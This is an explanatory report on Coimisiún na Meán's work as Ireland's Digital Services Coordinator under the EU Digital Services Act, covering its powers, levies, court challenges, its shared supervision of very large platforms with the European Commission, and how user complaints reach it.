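# Coimisiún na Meán as Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator under the EU Digital Services Act

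## What a Digital Services Coordinator is and how Ireland appointed one

Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's media regulator. Since 17 February 2024 it has also been the country's Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that supervises online companies' compliance with the Digital Services Act (DSA) and enforces it. The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, sets the European Union's rules for online intermediaries. Every member state must have a coordinator, but Ireland's has an unusually large job because many of the biggest platforms have their EU headquarters there. The High Court in *X Internet Unlimited Company v Coimisiún Na Meán* (2025) named Apple, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, Pinterest, Shein, Temu, TikTok and X as companies with very large services based in the state.

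### The DSA's four tiers

An intermediary carries, stores or publishes information that other people supply. Intermediaries include internet access providers, domain name registrars, cloud hosts, marketplaces, app stores and social networks. The DSA sets out how they must deal with content and users, but leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU law and national law. Its duties build up in four tiers. Coimisiún na Meán notes in its guide for providers that a company with several services can fall into more than one tier.

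Every intermediary, even one that only transmits data, must name a contact point for the authorities and publish clear terms and conditions. Hosting services, which store information at a user's request, must also let people report illegal content and give reasons when they remove a user's post. Online platforms are hosting services that spread what they store to the public, which includes social networks but not private cloud drives. Platforms must give users an internal complaints system and explain their recommender system, the software that selects and ranks what a user is shown. They may not use dark patterns, interface designs that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free choice. Small firms are exempt from most of the rules for platforms.

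The fourth tier is for very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and have been designated as very large by the European Commission ("the Commission"). Their providers must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

Each provider is supervised by one member state on behalf of the whole EU. Under Article 56, this is the state where the provider has its main establishment, roughly the place where it has its head office and exercises operational control. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a legal representative in a member state where it offers its services, and that state then supervises it. The authority in the supervising state is called the coordinator of establishment. A user in Lisbon with a complaint about a platform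 based in Dublin therefore ultimately depends on an Irish regulator. For very large platforms, however, the Commission shares the work and alone enforces the fourth tier.

### What Articles 49 to 51 require

Article 49 allows a member state to name several "competent authorities" for the DSA but only one coordinator. The coordinator is responsible for all supervision and enforcement in its state, except for tasks or sectors the state has assigned to another authority. It must still ensure national coordination on those.

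Article 50 requires a coordinator to act free of outside influence, direct or indirect, and bars it from seeking or taking instructions from any other public authority or private party. The state must give it enough money, staff and technical resources, and enough autonomy in managing its budget. A coordinator can still be subject to judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body's decision was lawful, and to proportionate accountability for its spending.

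Article 51 sets out the minimum powers of a Digital Services Coordinator. A coordinator must be able to demand information, inspect premises and question staff. It must also be able to accept binding commitments, order an infringement to stop, impose fines and periodic penalties, and adopt interim measures. As a last resort, it can ask a court to restrict access to a service.

An EU regulation binds companies directly, without any national statute, but national law has to give enforcers their powers. In *Minister Coveney announces the commencement of the Digital Services Act 2024* (2024), the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment gave this as the reason Ireland had to legislate.

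### The Irish appointment

Ireland gave the role to Coimisiún na Meán, a regulator less than a year old. It was established on 15 March 2023 under the Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022, which dissolved the Broadcasting Authority of Ireland and replaced it with a regulator with a wider remit. The President signed the Digital Services Act 2024 (the 2024 Act) on 11 February 2024. The minister signed the commencement order on 16 February, and the 2024 Act took effect the next day, when the DSA began to apply in full across the EU.

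The 2024 Act is hard to read on its own because most of it amends an older statute, the Broadcasting Act 2009. For example, in the Law Reform Commission's consolidated text, *Digital Services Act 2024* (2024), section 8 adds a subsection to section 7 of the Broadcasting Act, and that subsection makes Coimisiún na Meán both the coordinator and the competent authority for everything except Articles 30, 31 and 32 of the DSA.

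Those three articles require an online marketplace to establish who its traders are, to design its site so that traders can meet their own legal duties, and to tell buyers when it learns that a product was illegal. Section 44 makes the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, Ireland's consumer authority, responsible for them. It has its own investigators and can impose fines. Section 45 lets the two bodies sign a cooperation agreement under which they share information, consult each other and avoid acting where the other already is. The coordinator still represents Ireland at EU level. When the consumer authority opens an investigation, it notifies Coimisiún na Meán, which then notifies the European Commission, the other coordinators and the European Board for Digital Services, the advisory group to which all the coordinators belong.

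The rest of the powers went into Part 8B of the Broadcasting Act, and the section numbers below are the ones in that Act.

| Power | Section | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Enter business premises, inspect, demand information | 139ZK | Covers the company under investigation and other businesses that may know of the suspected infringement |
| Daily penalty for withholding information | 139ZLA | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover; a court must confirm it |
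| Interim measures | 139ZLB | Prima facie evidence of a continuing infringement, and a risk of serious harm before a final decision |
| Fine | 139ZS, 139ZW | Up to 6% of the previous year's turnover; up to 1% for obstruction or false information |
| Notice to end an infringement | 139ZZB, 139ZZBA | Daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for ignoring it |
| Access blocking | 139ZZCA, 139ZZCB | High Court order, for up to 28 days at a time |
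| Compliance notice | 139ZZGA | Only for listed articles, among them the ban on dark patterns; ignoring it is a crime |
| Commitment agreement | 139ZZGB | Binding on both sides; a breach can bring a fine of up to 6% |

These powers apply to providers whose main establishment or legal representative is in Ireland, and to providers from outside the EU that have failed to appoint a legal representative in any member state. Any member state may act against a provider in the second group, so the Irish regulator must give notice before acting, and it may not start if the Commission or another coordinator has already given notice for the same infringement.

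Access blocking, the most drastic-sounding power in the table, is available only in narrow circumstances. The regulator must first have exhausted its other powers and asked the provider's management to propose a remedy. The High Court must then find that the infringement is continuing, that it involves a crime threatening someone's life or safety, and that a block would be proportionate. The order requires another intermediary, such as an internet access provider or an app store, to cut off the offending service. A platform whose only infringement is a manipulative cancellation page could face a fine or a compliance notice, but not a block.

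A 2026 broadcasting bill in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, would amend the two of these sections that govern fines, 139ZS and 139ZW.

### Trusted flaggers and vetted researchers

A coordinator also certifies out-of-court bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms, and awards trusted flagger status to organisations that have proven expertise in spotting illegal content and are independent of the platforms. Platforms must deal with a trusted flagger's notices first and without undue delay, but they still decide whether to remove the content. An organisation established in Ireland applies to Coimisiún na Meán for the status under section 190. The Central Bank of Ireland, which regulates the country's financial firms, was the first to obtain it. Coimisiún na Meán suspends the status while it investigates a flagger, and can revoke it. Posing as a trusted flagger is an offence.

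Vetting researchers gives the Irish regulator influence well beyond Ireland. Article 40 of the DSA entitles approved researchers to data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, and the coordinator in the country where the platform is established decides who qualifies. A researcher in another member state may apply to the coordinator there, which makes a first assessment and forwards the application; section 187 then treats it as an Irish application. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose how the research is funded and be able to keep the data secure. If they meet the conditions, Coimisiún na Meán sends the platform a reasoned request, and the platform must provide the data. A rejected applicant has 14 days to ask for a review by an independent person, who can only recommend that the regulator reconsider. The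 system barely operated for more than a year because it needed detailed rules from the Commission, which took effect in October 2025.

### Who pays

The state initially funded the coordinator function. According to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment, the government allocated €2.7 million in 2023 to set it up and €6 million for 2024. The Digital Services (Levy) Act 2024 then widened the range of companies the regulator could levy, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Response to Consultation 2025 Levy Order* (2025) lists intermediaries and hosting services among them. Under section 21 of the Broadcasting Act, the regulator must try to raise enough from levies to cover the costs it does not meet in other ways.

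Coimisiún na Meán starts its budget from staffing, according to its *2026 Estimates Methodology and Considerations* (2026). It takes each team's existing headcount, adds planned recruitment and pay rises, and divides the cost among seven categories of levy. Broadcasters pay in proportion to income, while online services pay by average monthly users, and services with fewer than a million users pay nothing. Several companies objected to that exemption when the regulator consulted on the 2026 levy, arguing that large services were subsidising the supervision of small ones. In its *Response to Consultation* (2025), Coimisiún na Meán kept the exemption but promised to consider it further during 2026.

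The harder complaint was that very large platforms would pay twice for supervision. They already owe the European Commission a yearly supervisory fee under Article 43 of the DSA, and one respondent wanted the Irish regulator to exclude from its levy any cost connected with supervision that the Commission leads. Coimisiún na Meán replied that the DSA assigns tasks directly to coordinators, including helping with the Commission's own investigations, and gives them no way to recover the expense from the Commission. It added that its levies together come to no more than its estimated costs. That is a fair answer to the charge that it collects the same cost twice. The reply leaves open how much, if at all, the Commission's fee affects a particular company's levy, and section 21(9) requires the regulator to consider the relevance of that fee when it makes a levy order.

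Meta and WhatsApp have taken this point to court. They want the High Court to quash the levy order under which the regulator charged them a total of €12,921,438, according to The Irish Times report *Meta and WhatsApp given leave to seek judicial review of €12.9m levy*. That is more than twice the state's whole allocation for the coordinator function in 2024, although the levies also pay for the regulator's work under other laws. The companies argue that they received bare invoices instead of the proper notices the law required, and that they could not check the calculation or see how the regulator had taken the Commission's fee into account. The order they name has the same title as the order for 2026, Coimisiún na Meán's *Broadcasting Act 2009 (Section 21) Levy Order 2025* (2025). Article 9 of the order for 2026 requires a notice to state the amount and the payment dates, but does not mention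 how the amount was calculated. This may be why the companies are challenging the order itself as well as the invoices.

Judge Mary Rose Gearty gave permission for the case after hearing only the companies' side, so her decision doesn't indicate who will win. She adjourned the case to April 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

### The regulator's other online laws

Coimisiún na Meán also regulates platforms outside its role as coordinator. It supervises hosting services under the EU's Terrorist Content Online Regulation, which requires them to remove terrorist material within an hour of an official order. It also wrote and enforces Ireland's Online Safety Code, which applies to video-sharing platforms and is based on a different EU law, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. A single violent video on Facebook could raise questions under the Regulation, the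 Code and the DSA. The same supervision teams handle all three, and investigations under the Code and the DSA both run under Part 8B, but the penalties differ. The maximum fine for a breach of the Code is €20 million or 10% of relevant turnover, whichever is greater, while the maximum under the DSA is 6% of turnover.

The regulator adopted the Code on 10 October 2024. X asked the High Court to strike down parts of it, and the issue was whether the Code and the DSA can coexist. The directive sets minimum rules that member states may exceed, but the DSA fully harmonises its field, so states may not add their own rules there. Article 14 of the DSA already governs platforms' terms and conditions, and X argued that Ireland therefore could not also require those terms to ban certain videos and provide for the suspension of users who post them. X also argued that the directive permits controls on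 access to content harmful to minors, but not an outright prohibition.

Mr Justice Conleth Bradley of the High Court rejected the challenge on 29 July 2025. He relied on Article 2(4) of the DSA, which preserves other EU laws on related subjects, including the directive. He found that the DSA and the directive are complementary, and that full harmonisation under the DSA does not displace the directive's requirements for video platforms. Another High Court judge dismissed separate challenges by Reddit and Tumblr and upheld the regulator's decisions to class them as video-sharing platforms, Echo Live reported in *Court dismisses actions taken by Reddit and Tumblr against Ireland's media regulator*.

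The reasoning on harmonisation is not yet settled law. On 20 January 2026, in *X Internet Unlimited Company -v- Coimisiún Na Meán [No. 2]* (2026), the High Court allowed X to go to the Court of Appeal. According to Decisis's *Permission granted for appeal on scope of national and EU online safety*, the court certified the questions about the Code and the DSA as points of exceptional public importance. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If X won, the regulator would lose part of the Code but keep its powers as coordinator, including those over the DSA's own requirement that platforms open to minors give them a high level of privacy, safety and security.

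Meanwhile, on 8 September 2026, the regulator opened its first investigation under the Code, into the provider of X. According to *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (Molloy, 2026), the regulator suspects that X's age checks do not keep children away from pornography and extreme violence, and that its parental controls are weak and hard to find. Under section 12(10) of the Code, asking users to declare their own age is not enough. The appeal may pose little risk to the investigation, because the July 2025 ruling does not list section 12(10) or the parental control rules in section 14 among the provisions upheld against X's challenge. Both deal with access to content, which is the kind of control X had said the directive allows.

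## How Ireland, the Commission and the European Board share supervision of very large platforms

Ireland is the coordinator of establishment for 17 of the 28 services on the European Commission's list of services designated as very large, as updated on 6 November 2026. Google has five of the 17 (Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping), Meta has three (Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp) and the Microsoft group has two (Bing and LinkedIn). The other seven are Apple's App Store, TikTok, X, Pinterest, Shein, Temu and ChatGPT. The Netherlands has the second-highest number, with six. Ireland's share was slightly larger in December 2023, at 13 of 19, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *European Commission proceedings against X*.

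ChatGPT is the newest Irish entry and the only AI chatbot on the list. The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, with 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU. The list names ChatGPT itself, not just its web search function, and gives OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider's main establishment. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The Commission will supervise ChatGPT with Coimisiún na Meán, according to a copy of its announcement published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York. Ireland's part may be small, because the ban on dark patterns and the general rules on recommender systems apply to online platforms, and the Commission has classed ChatGPT as a search engine.

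### Who enforces which duty

Article 56 gives the state where a provider has its main establishment exclusive power over that provider, with some exceptions. Under paragraph 2, only the Commission can enforce Articles 33 to 43, which set extra duties for very large services. Paragraph 3 lets the Commission enforce the DSA's other duties against those services too. Under paragraph 4, the state of main establishment can also enforce these other duties, but only where the Commission has not opened proceedings "for the same infringement".

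| Duties | Before the Commission opens proceedings | After it opens them |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 33 to 43 (very large services only) | Commission | Commission |
| Other duties, very large service based in Ireland | Ireland or the Commission | Commission, for that infringement |
| All duties, smaller service based in Ireland | Ireland | Does not arise: the Commission has no such power |

Under Article 66, when the Commission opens proceedings, it notifies the provider, all the coordinators and the Board. The coordinators must then send the Commission any information they hold on the suspected infringement, and the host state loses its power to pursue that infringement. This applies even if an Irish investigation is already under way, and the Commission does not need Ireland's consent.

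Much therefore depends on what counts as the same infringement, which the DSA does not define. It is clearly narrower than "the same company", because Ireland opened its own cases on Facebook and Instagram two years after the Commission opened proceedings on them in April and May 2024. It is probably also narrower than "the same article". eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* explains that the Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for breaching Article 25(1), the ban on dark patterns, because X's paid blue checkmark misled users about who had been verified. Nothing in Article 56 suggests that this would stop Ireland from investigating a different deceptive design on X.

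### The two Meta investigations

On 5 May 2026 Coimisiún na Meán opened two investigations into Meta over how Facebook and Instagram let people choose their feeds. By default, recommender systems on such platforms rank posts by profiling, based on what a person likes, watches and lingers on. The DSA requires platforms to offer users an alternative, and sets out the duties in three articles.

Article 38 requires very large services to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Only the Commission can enforce it. Article 27(3) applies to online platforms generally. Where a platform has several ranking options, users must be able to select one and change it at any time, using a control that is directly and easily accessible from where the ranked content appears. Ireland can enforce that duty and the ban on dark patterns in Article 25(1). Coimisiún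 na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) cites both. The regulator is examining whether users can easily reach and keep a feed that does not rely on profiling, and whether the design steers them away from it. Its suspicions came from its own supervision and from complaints, including one by civil society groups.

The Irish case therefore depends on Meta offering an alternative to its profiled feed. If Meta offered only a profiled feed, Article 27(3) would not apply, because it covers only platforms with more than one option. The missing option would then be a matter for the Commission.

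In practice the division is less clear. A company that hides the feed that doesn't use profiling several menus deep has arguably not provided it, so the Commission could have brought a case under Article 38 on the same facts. It left the matter to the Irish regulator, which reports that it cooperated closely with the Commission and other coordinators before opening the investigations. This suggests that they had discussed who would act. The Commission could still open proceedings on the same infringements, and the Irish regulator would then have to stop its investigations.

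The maximum fine is 6% of annual turnover, whoever leads the investigation. Carolan (2026), in *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe*, put Meta's maximum at $12 billion for each violation, based on its published revenue for the previous year. Meta has gone to court to halt both investigations, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026).

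### Grok and Shein: the Commission leads

Ireland has a supporting role in the European Commission's case about Grok, the AI tool built into X. On 26 January 2026, the Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* that it would examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Those risks included the spread of manipulated sexually explicit images, some of which might amount to child sexual abuse material. The Commission also extended its 2023 investigation of X's recommender systems to cover X's planned switch to a system based on Grok.

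According to *EC probes Grok, X* (Mann, 2026), the suspected infringements concern Articles 34, 35 and 42, which require very large services to assess their risks, reduce them and report on them. The Commission added its usual notice that opening proceedings relieves national authorities of their powers over the suspected infringements. The notice had no effect here because only the Commission could enforce these three articles in the first place. Coimisiún na Meán's statement on Grok also described the risk duties as the Commission's responsibility, and told people worried about images of themselves or others to go to the Irish police. The Irish regulator could still use the powers it shares with the Commission to examine a related question, such as whether X gives users an easy way to report an illegal image.

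The Shein case, which the Commission opened on 17 February 2026, involves both kinds of duty. The Commission is investigating how the online retailer keeps illegal products off its site, after concerns about child-like sex dolls, and whether features such as points and rewards make shopping addictive. It is also examining the transparency of Shein's recommender systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026). This covers Shein's duty to explain how it ranks products, which Ireland could otherwise have enforced, and its duty to offer an option without profiling. In Meta's case, by contrast, Coimisiún na Meán kept enforcement of the shared duties.

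Ireland kept one part of the Shein matter. As the Commission opened its case, the Irish regulator sent Shein its own request for information under Article 28, which requires platforms open to minors to protect them. According to the Irish Examiner's *Irish body to assist EU probe into Shein*, the regulator asked how accessible the service is to children and what stops them from buying products unsuitable for their age. It called the request part of a "joint effort" with the Commission. The Commission had already sent Shein three requests since June 2024, partly about the protection of minors, according to Irish Legal News' *Formal investigation into Shein under EU Digital Services Act*, so both authorities have questioned the company on much the same subject.

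### The four Commission cases with Irish support

When Coimisiún na Meán announced the Meta investigations, it said it was involved in four others opened by the Commission but did not name them. Carolan identified them as two into TikTok, one into X and one into Shein. Molloy still counted four in September 2026.

The Shein case is the one from February 2026, and the X case is most likely the Grok investigation, since the Commission formally associated Ireland with it. Going by the dates on the Commission's list, the TikTok case is either the one from February 2024 or the one from December 2024. The Commission settled its only other proceedings against TikTok, opened in April 2024 over the TikTok Lite app, by accepting binding commitments that August. Ireland promised to help with the February 2024 case on the day it opened, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Digital services*.

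The Commission can request this help under Article 66(3), which allows it to ask any coordinator concerned for support. A coordinator that receives a request can use its own investigative powers over information, people and premises in its territory. Irish officials could therefore question staff or inspect files on the Commission's behalf at companies with head offices in Dublin, although the Commission also has its own powers to do this. Ireland accepted two such requests in 2024, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Annual Activity Report* (2025). It has also forwarded users' complaints to the Commission as evidence, according to a briefing published by EACCNY. Apart from the Shein request, the regulator has said little publicly about what its staff have done in each case.

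This kind of support is separate from every coordinator's duty to hand over information once proceedings open. Bundesnetzagentur (2025), the German coordinator, says this duty covers "all available information on the possible violations". The Commission does not have to ask for more. The four cases Carolan listed do not include the Commission's long-running cases on Meta or its case on Temu, although Ireland is the host state for both companies. Three weeks after she wrote, the Commission fined Temu €200 million.

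### How other coordinators can press Ireland to act

Articles 57 to 60 deal with states that do not host a provider but whose residents use its service. The DSA calls these states' authorities coordinators of destination. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, Article 57 requires the coordinator of establishment to tell them, the Board and the Commission when it opens an investigation and when it intends to take a final decision. It can also ask coordinators of destination for information or for help gathering evidence in their territory. They have two months to comply and may refuse only on limited grounds, for example that the request is disproportionate or that complying would break the law.

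Suppose the Portuguese coordinator suspects that a platform based in Dublin is breaking the DSA in a way that harms users in Portugal. It cannot investigate the platform itself, but under Article 58 it can send Coimisiún na Meán a reasoned request to assess the matter and take the necessary measures, unless the Commission is already investigating the same infringement. If at least three coordinators share the suspicion, they can ask the Board to make the request. The Irish regulator must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within two months with its assessment and an account of any measures it has taken or plans to take. The two-month period is suspended while the regulator waits for any further information it has requested.

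If Ireland does not reply in time, or the Board disagrees with its answer, Article 59 allows the Board to refer the matter to the Commission. The Commission then has two months to assess it, after consulting the Irish regulator. If it finds the Irish response inadequate, it asks for a review. Ireland must again take utmost account of the Commission's views, adopt the necessary measures, and report back within two more months. The process can take six months or longer, including any pauses and the time the Board needs to decide, and the Irish regulator is still in charge of the case at the end.

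Coordinators can also investigate together under Article 60. The coordinator of establishment launches and leads the investigation, either on its own initiative or after the Board recommends it at the request of at least three coordinators. The participants have three months to finish unless they agree otherwise, and the lead coordinator must share its preliminary position within a month after that. If it misses that deadline, or is slow to start an investigation that the Board has recommended, the Board can refer the case to the Commission. Molloy also uses "joint investigations" for the four Commission cases, but the Commission leads those under Article 66.

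Under Article 65, any coordinator can ask the Commission to assess a very large service instead of going through Ireland. It can do this if it suspects a breach of the extra duties on such services, or a systemic breach of any other duty that seriously affects users in its state. The Commission can then open proceedings without waiting for Ireland to reply.

### The Board and Ireland's seat

Under Articles 61 to 63 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the Commission chairs the Board, convenes its meetings and prepares the agenda, but has no vote. Each member state has one vote, so Ireland, with 17 of the 28 very large services, has the same voting power as a state with none. The Board decides by simple majority.

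The Board can advise the Commission to open proceedings and can comment on the Commission's preliminary findings. It can also address opinions and recommendations to a coordinator. These are not binding, but a coordinator that departs from one must give its reasons. The Board's more routine work is to align practice across the EU. Each year it reports on the systemic risks that very large services create. It adopted the second report in Brussels on 1 July 2026, according to *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report*, a notice from AKOS, the Slovenian coordinator. In its *Annual Work Plan* for late 2025 to late 2026, the Board describes the coordinators and the Commission as "a cohesive team".

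Coimisiún na Meán holds Ireland's seat on the European Board and must send a senior official. Its annual DSA report does not name the official, but it is most likely John Evans, whom Coimisiún na Meán's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) lists as Digital Services Commissioner. Evans is an economist who spent ten years enforcing competition law and eight at ComReg, Ireland's communications regulator. Carolan describes him as the public face of Coimisiún na Meán's enforcement work, though he shares responsibility for the DSA with the Online Safety Commissioner, Niamh Hodnett.

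The record of Ireland's work on the Board is fullest for 2024, when Coimisiún na Meán attended all 12 meetings and sent experts to every working group. As vice-chair of the group on the protection of minors, it helped gather the coordinators' views on the Commission's guidelines for Article 28. It sat on the editorial group for an elections toolkit and helped draft an agreement among coordinators on handling researchers' requests for data. It also worked on common procedures for complaints. Ireland has a clear interest in these because other coordinators send it their users' complaints about platforms based there. This work gives Ireland some influence over how the whole EU applies the DSA, but the regulator's own account does not show how often its view prevailed.

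### The objection that too much depends on Ireland

Critics worry that the DSA will repeat the EU's experience with data protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one national authority leads each cross-border case, and for many of the same companies it is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Other authorities can object to its draft decision, but they usually have to wait for one, so a delay in Ireland holds up the case for all of them. Critics have long accused the Irish authority of such delays, and have asked whether a small state that relies on technology companies for jobs and tax will regulate them firmly. In May 2026, Carolan wrote that Brussels was pressing Ireland to improve its "lackluster performance" as Europe's de facto technology regulator.

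The DSA's defenders can reply that its drafters anticipated this problem. The Commission's original proposal of December 2020 had the host state enforce the very large platforms' duties first, with the Commission stepping in later. The final text gave the Commission sole power to enforce those duties and let it take over enforcement of the platforms' other duties. The Commission has used these powers against companies based in Ireland. Of the three DSA fines on its list, two went to Irish-based companies, X and Temu, and neither required an Irish decision. The third, €550 million, went to AliExpress, which is based in the Netherlands.

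The DSA is weaker than the GDPR in at least one respect, the power of its Board. Under the GDPR, the board of national data protection authorities can settle a dispute with a decision that binds the lead authority, whereas the DSA's Board can only advise, object and refer. If the host state is passive, users in other member states therefore depend mostly on the Commission's willingness to act. The Commission is a political body without the guarantees of independence that Article 50 requires for coordinators.

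Carolan cites a report by the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the EU postponed a competition fine on Google's parent company after Commission President Ursula von der Leyen intervened. That case arose under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and the account rests on the newspaper's sources. The report still points to a weakness in the reply, because the Commission also decides whether to pursue American platforms under the DSA. The Commission's record since then is mixed. Both of its later DSA fines went to Chinese-owned marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, but in July 2026 it also issued new preliminary findings against Meta.

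The reply is weakest for services with fewer than 45 million monthly users, because the Commission cannot open DSA proceedings against them, however badly the host state performs. If a mid-sized platform is based in Dublin, a coordinator in another member state can use only the slow process in Articles 58 and 59, and Ireland makes the final decision.

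## How complaints reach the Irish regulator and what it does with them

One of the four routes open to a user is a complaint to Coimisiún na Meán under Article 53 of the DSA, alleging that a company has broken the Act. Such a complaint does not ask the regulator to rule on a single post, though many people expect a regulator to order the removal of an abusive one. The word "complaint" also causes some confusion because the DSA uses it for an appeal inside a platform as well.

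| Route | Who decides | What the user asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of illegal content (Article 16) | The platform | Removal of the content |
| Internal appeal (Article 20) | The platform again | A different decision |
| Out-of-court dispute (Article 21) | An independent certified body | A non-binding decision on the platform's handling of the content or account |
| Complaint to a coordinator (Article 53) | The coordinators | Action against the platform for breaking the DSA |

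The DSA does not require users to take these routes in order, but the Irish regulator recommends reporting the content to the platform first, then appealing, and contacting the regulator only if that fails. John Evans, its Digital Services Commissioner, told the Irish Examiner (*Coimisiún na Meán is investigating social media firms*) that there was a "degree of confusion" about the regulator's role, and some disappointment. He said the regulator checks whether a platform's reporting and appeal systems work, which is "not about individual pieces of content". He acknowledged that a victim of abuse may already have been harmed by the time those steps are over.

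### A rejected report from Germany

Suppose a user in Germany sees a post on X that she believes is incitement to hatred, which is a crime there. She sends X a notice under Article 16 with a link to the post, her reasons for thinking it illegal and her contact details. X must confirm receipt, decide diligently and objectively, and tell her the outcome and how she can challenge it. X then decides to leave the post up.

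She now has at least six months to appeal under Article 20. The appeal is free, and X may not leave the decision to software alone. If X rejects the appeal, she can take the dispute to any certified body that handles cases about X. The body normally has 90 days to decide. X must engage with it in good faith but does not have to follow its decision, and she can also sue.

No regulator has been involved so far. To complain under Article 53, the user has to allege that X broke the DSA, rather than that the post is illegal. She might say that X never told her the outcome of her report, or that she could not find a way to appeal. Article 16 also requires X to decide reports diligently and objectively, so a long run of plainly wrong decisions could be evidence of a defective system, though one disputed decision would rarely be enough.

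Her complaint goes to the coordinator in the country where she lives, the Bundesnetzagentur. She can upload screenshots as evidence through its online form, which states that the authority cannot get illegal content removed. The Bundesnetzagentur assesses the complaint and, "where appropriate", sends it to Ireland, and may add an opinion. According to its *Activity report 2025* (2026), its staff translate each forwarded complaint into English and enter it by hand into AGORA, the European Commission's information-sharing system.

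The words "where appropriate" give the coordinator that first receives a complaint considerable discretion. Germany's coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, received 2,033 DSA complaints in 2025 and forwarded 255 of them, about one in eight, to other member states, including 237 to Ireland. A German user's complaint about a platform based in Dublin may therefore not reach the Irish regulator.

### Appeals Centre Europe

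Ireland has its own out-of-court dispute settlement body, Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It could not help the user in this example because it does not cover X. Coimisiún na Meán certified the centre for five years from 26 September 2024, with expertise in how platforms apply their own terms and conditions (Coimisiún na Meán, 2024). To be certified, a body must be independent of platforms and users, and may not tie its members' pay to the outcome of cases.

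The centre opened in November 2024 with a one-time grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. It is now funded by fees that platforms pay for each case, and is free for users. The public broadcaster RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reported that the centre received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which more than 12,000 were within its scope. It issued more than 10,000 decisions, but platforms had let it see the disputed content in fewer than 3,000 of those cases. When it had seen the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Users mostly bring decisions they think are mistaken, so this figure is not an estimate of how often platforms get things wrong in general.

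Users who win a dispute over an account suspension can gain little from it. The centre had more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions. By the end of March 2026 it had decided fewer than 150 of them after receiving the content, and it found for the user by default in the rest. It also knew of only a "handful of cases" in which a platform had removed harmful content after losing. The DSA lets platforms reject these decisions, but a platform that routinely withholds the material is arguably not engaging in good faith as Article 21 requires, which would be a proper subject for an Article 53 complaint.

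### From the contact centre to the supervision team

Most people start with Coimisiún na Meán's contact centre, which explains their rights and helps those who have had trouble reporting content or are unhappy with a platform's response. The regulator said in eolas Magazine's *Technology and innovation report* that every contact contributes to its supervision and enforcement work. A call can therefore be useful even if the caller never makes a formal complaint.

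Formal complaints go to a separate team, which also receives those forwarded through AGORA. Its procedure comes from the Broadcasting Act 2009. The team makes an initial assessment and then a further one, and tells the complainant and the provider what it proposes to do. It considers the provider's representations before making a final decision, and notifies both of the result. Coimisiún na Meán's activity report for 2024 mentions inviting representations from the provider but not from the complainant, although Article 53 of the Digital Services Act gives both a right to be heard.

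The team can close a complaint, or transfer it to another coordinator or to Ireland's consumer authority. It can also refer the information to the platform supervision team, which monitors how companies comply. Supervisors can question a company, press it to fix a problem, or raise a suspected breach with the regulator's investigators, who are separate from the supervision team. The user does not, at any stage, get an order requiring the company to take down or restore a post.

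Complaints can lead to wider action by the regulator. In September 2024 it began a formal review of how platforms let users report illegal content. One in three of its DSA complaints concerned difficulties with reporting such content, according to SCL's *Coimisiún na Meán reviews online platforms’ compliance with Digital Services Act*. The regulator also drew on calls to the contact centre and complaints from other coordinators. It sent platforms 18 formal requests for information that year about their reporting tools and contact points. In December 2025 it opened investigations into TikTok and LinkedIn over the DSA article on reporting tools.

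A complaint may also add to concerns the regulator already has. Coimisiún na Meán's investigation into X's appeal system, opened in November 2025, arose from its supervision team's own concerns. The regulator said that one user's complaint and information from HateAid, a non-governmental organisation, had added to those concerns.

### How many complaints Ireland receives

Article 55 requires each coordinator to publish a yearly report that includes the number of complaints it received and an overview of what happened to them. Coimisiún na Meán received 322 complaints in 2024. It sent one to Germany and 12 to the consumer authority, and neither Irish body opened an investigation that year because of a complaint. Its report for 2024 gives no figures for complaints closed, referred to the supervision team or received from other states, and no breakdown by subject. The one-in-three figure from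 September 2024 is the best published guide to what people complained about.

The Irish report for 2025 does not appear to be out, as the regulator's DSA page listed only the 2024 report in March 2026. But Ireland's total has very probably risen sharply, judging by the complaints it received from Germany and Latvia. Germany sent Ireland 237 complaints in 2025, up from 83 in 2024, according to the *DSA Report* by the German technology site heise online. Latvia sent another 14, according to the *DSC annual activity report 2025* by PTAC, the Latvian coordinator. Together, the two countries sent 251 complaints in 2025, more than three-quarters of the total Ireland reported for 2024.

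The German regulator reported that most of the complaints it received in 2025 were about poor explanations for decisions on content and accounts, or about reporting systems that were hard to use (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Both kinds of complaint fit Article 53 well because they concern how a platform treats its users and can be checked without deciding whether a particular post was lawful.

### The complaint about Meta's feeds

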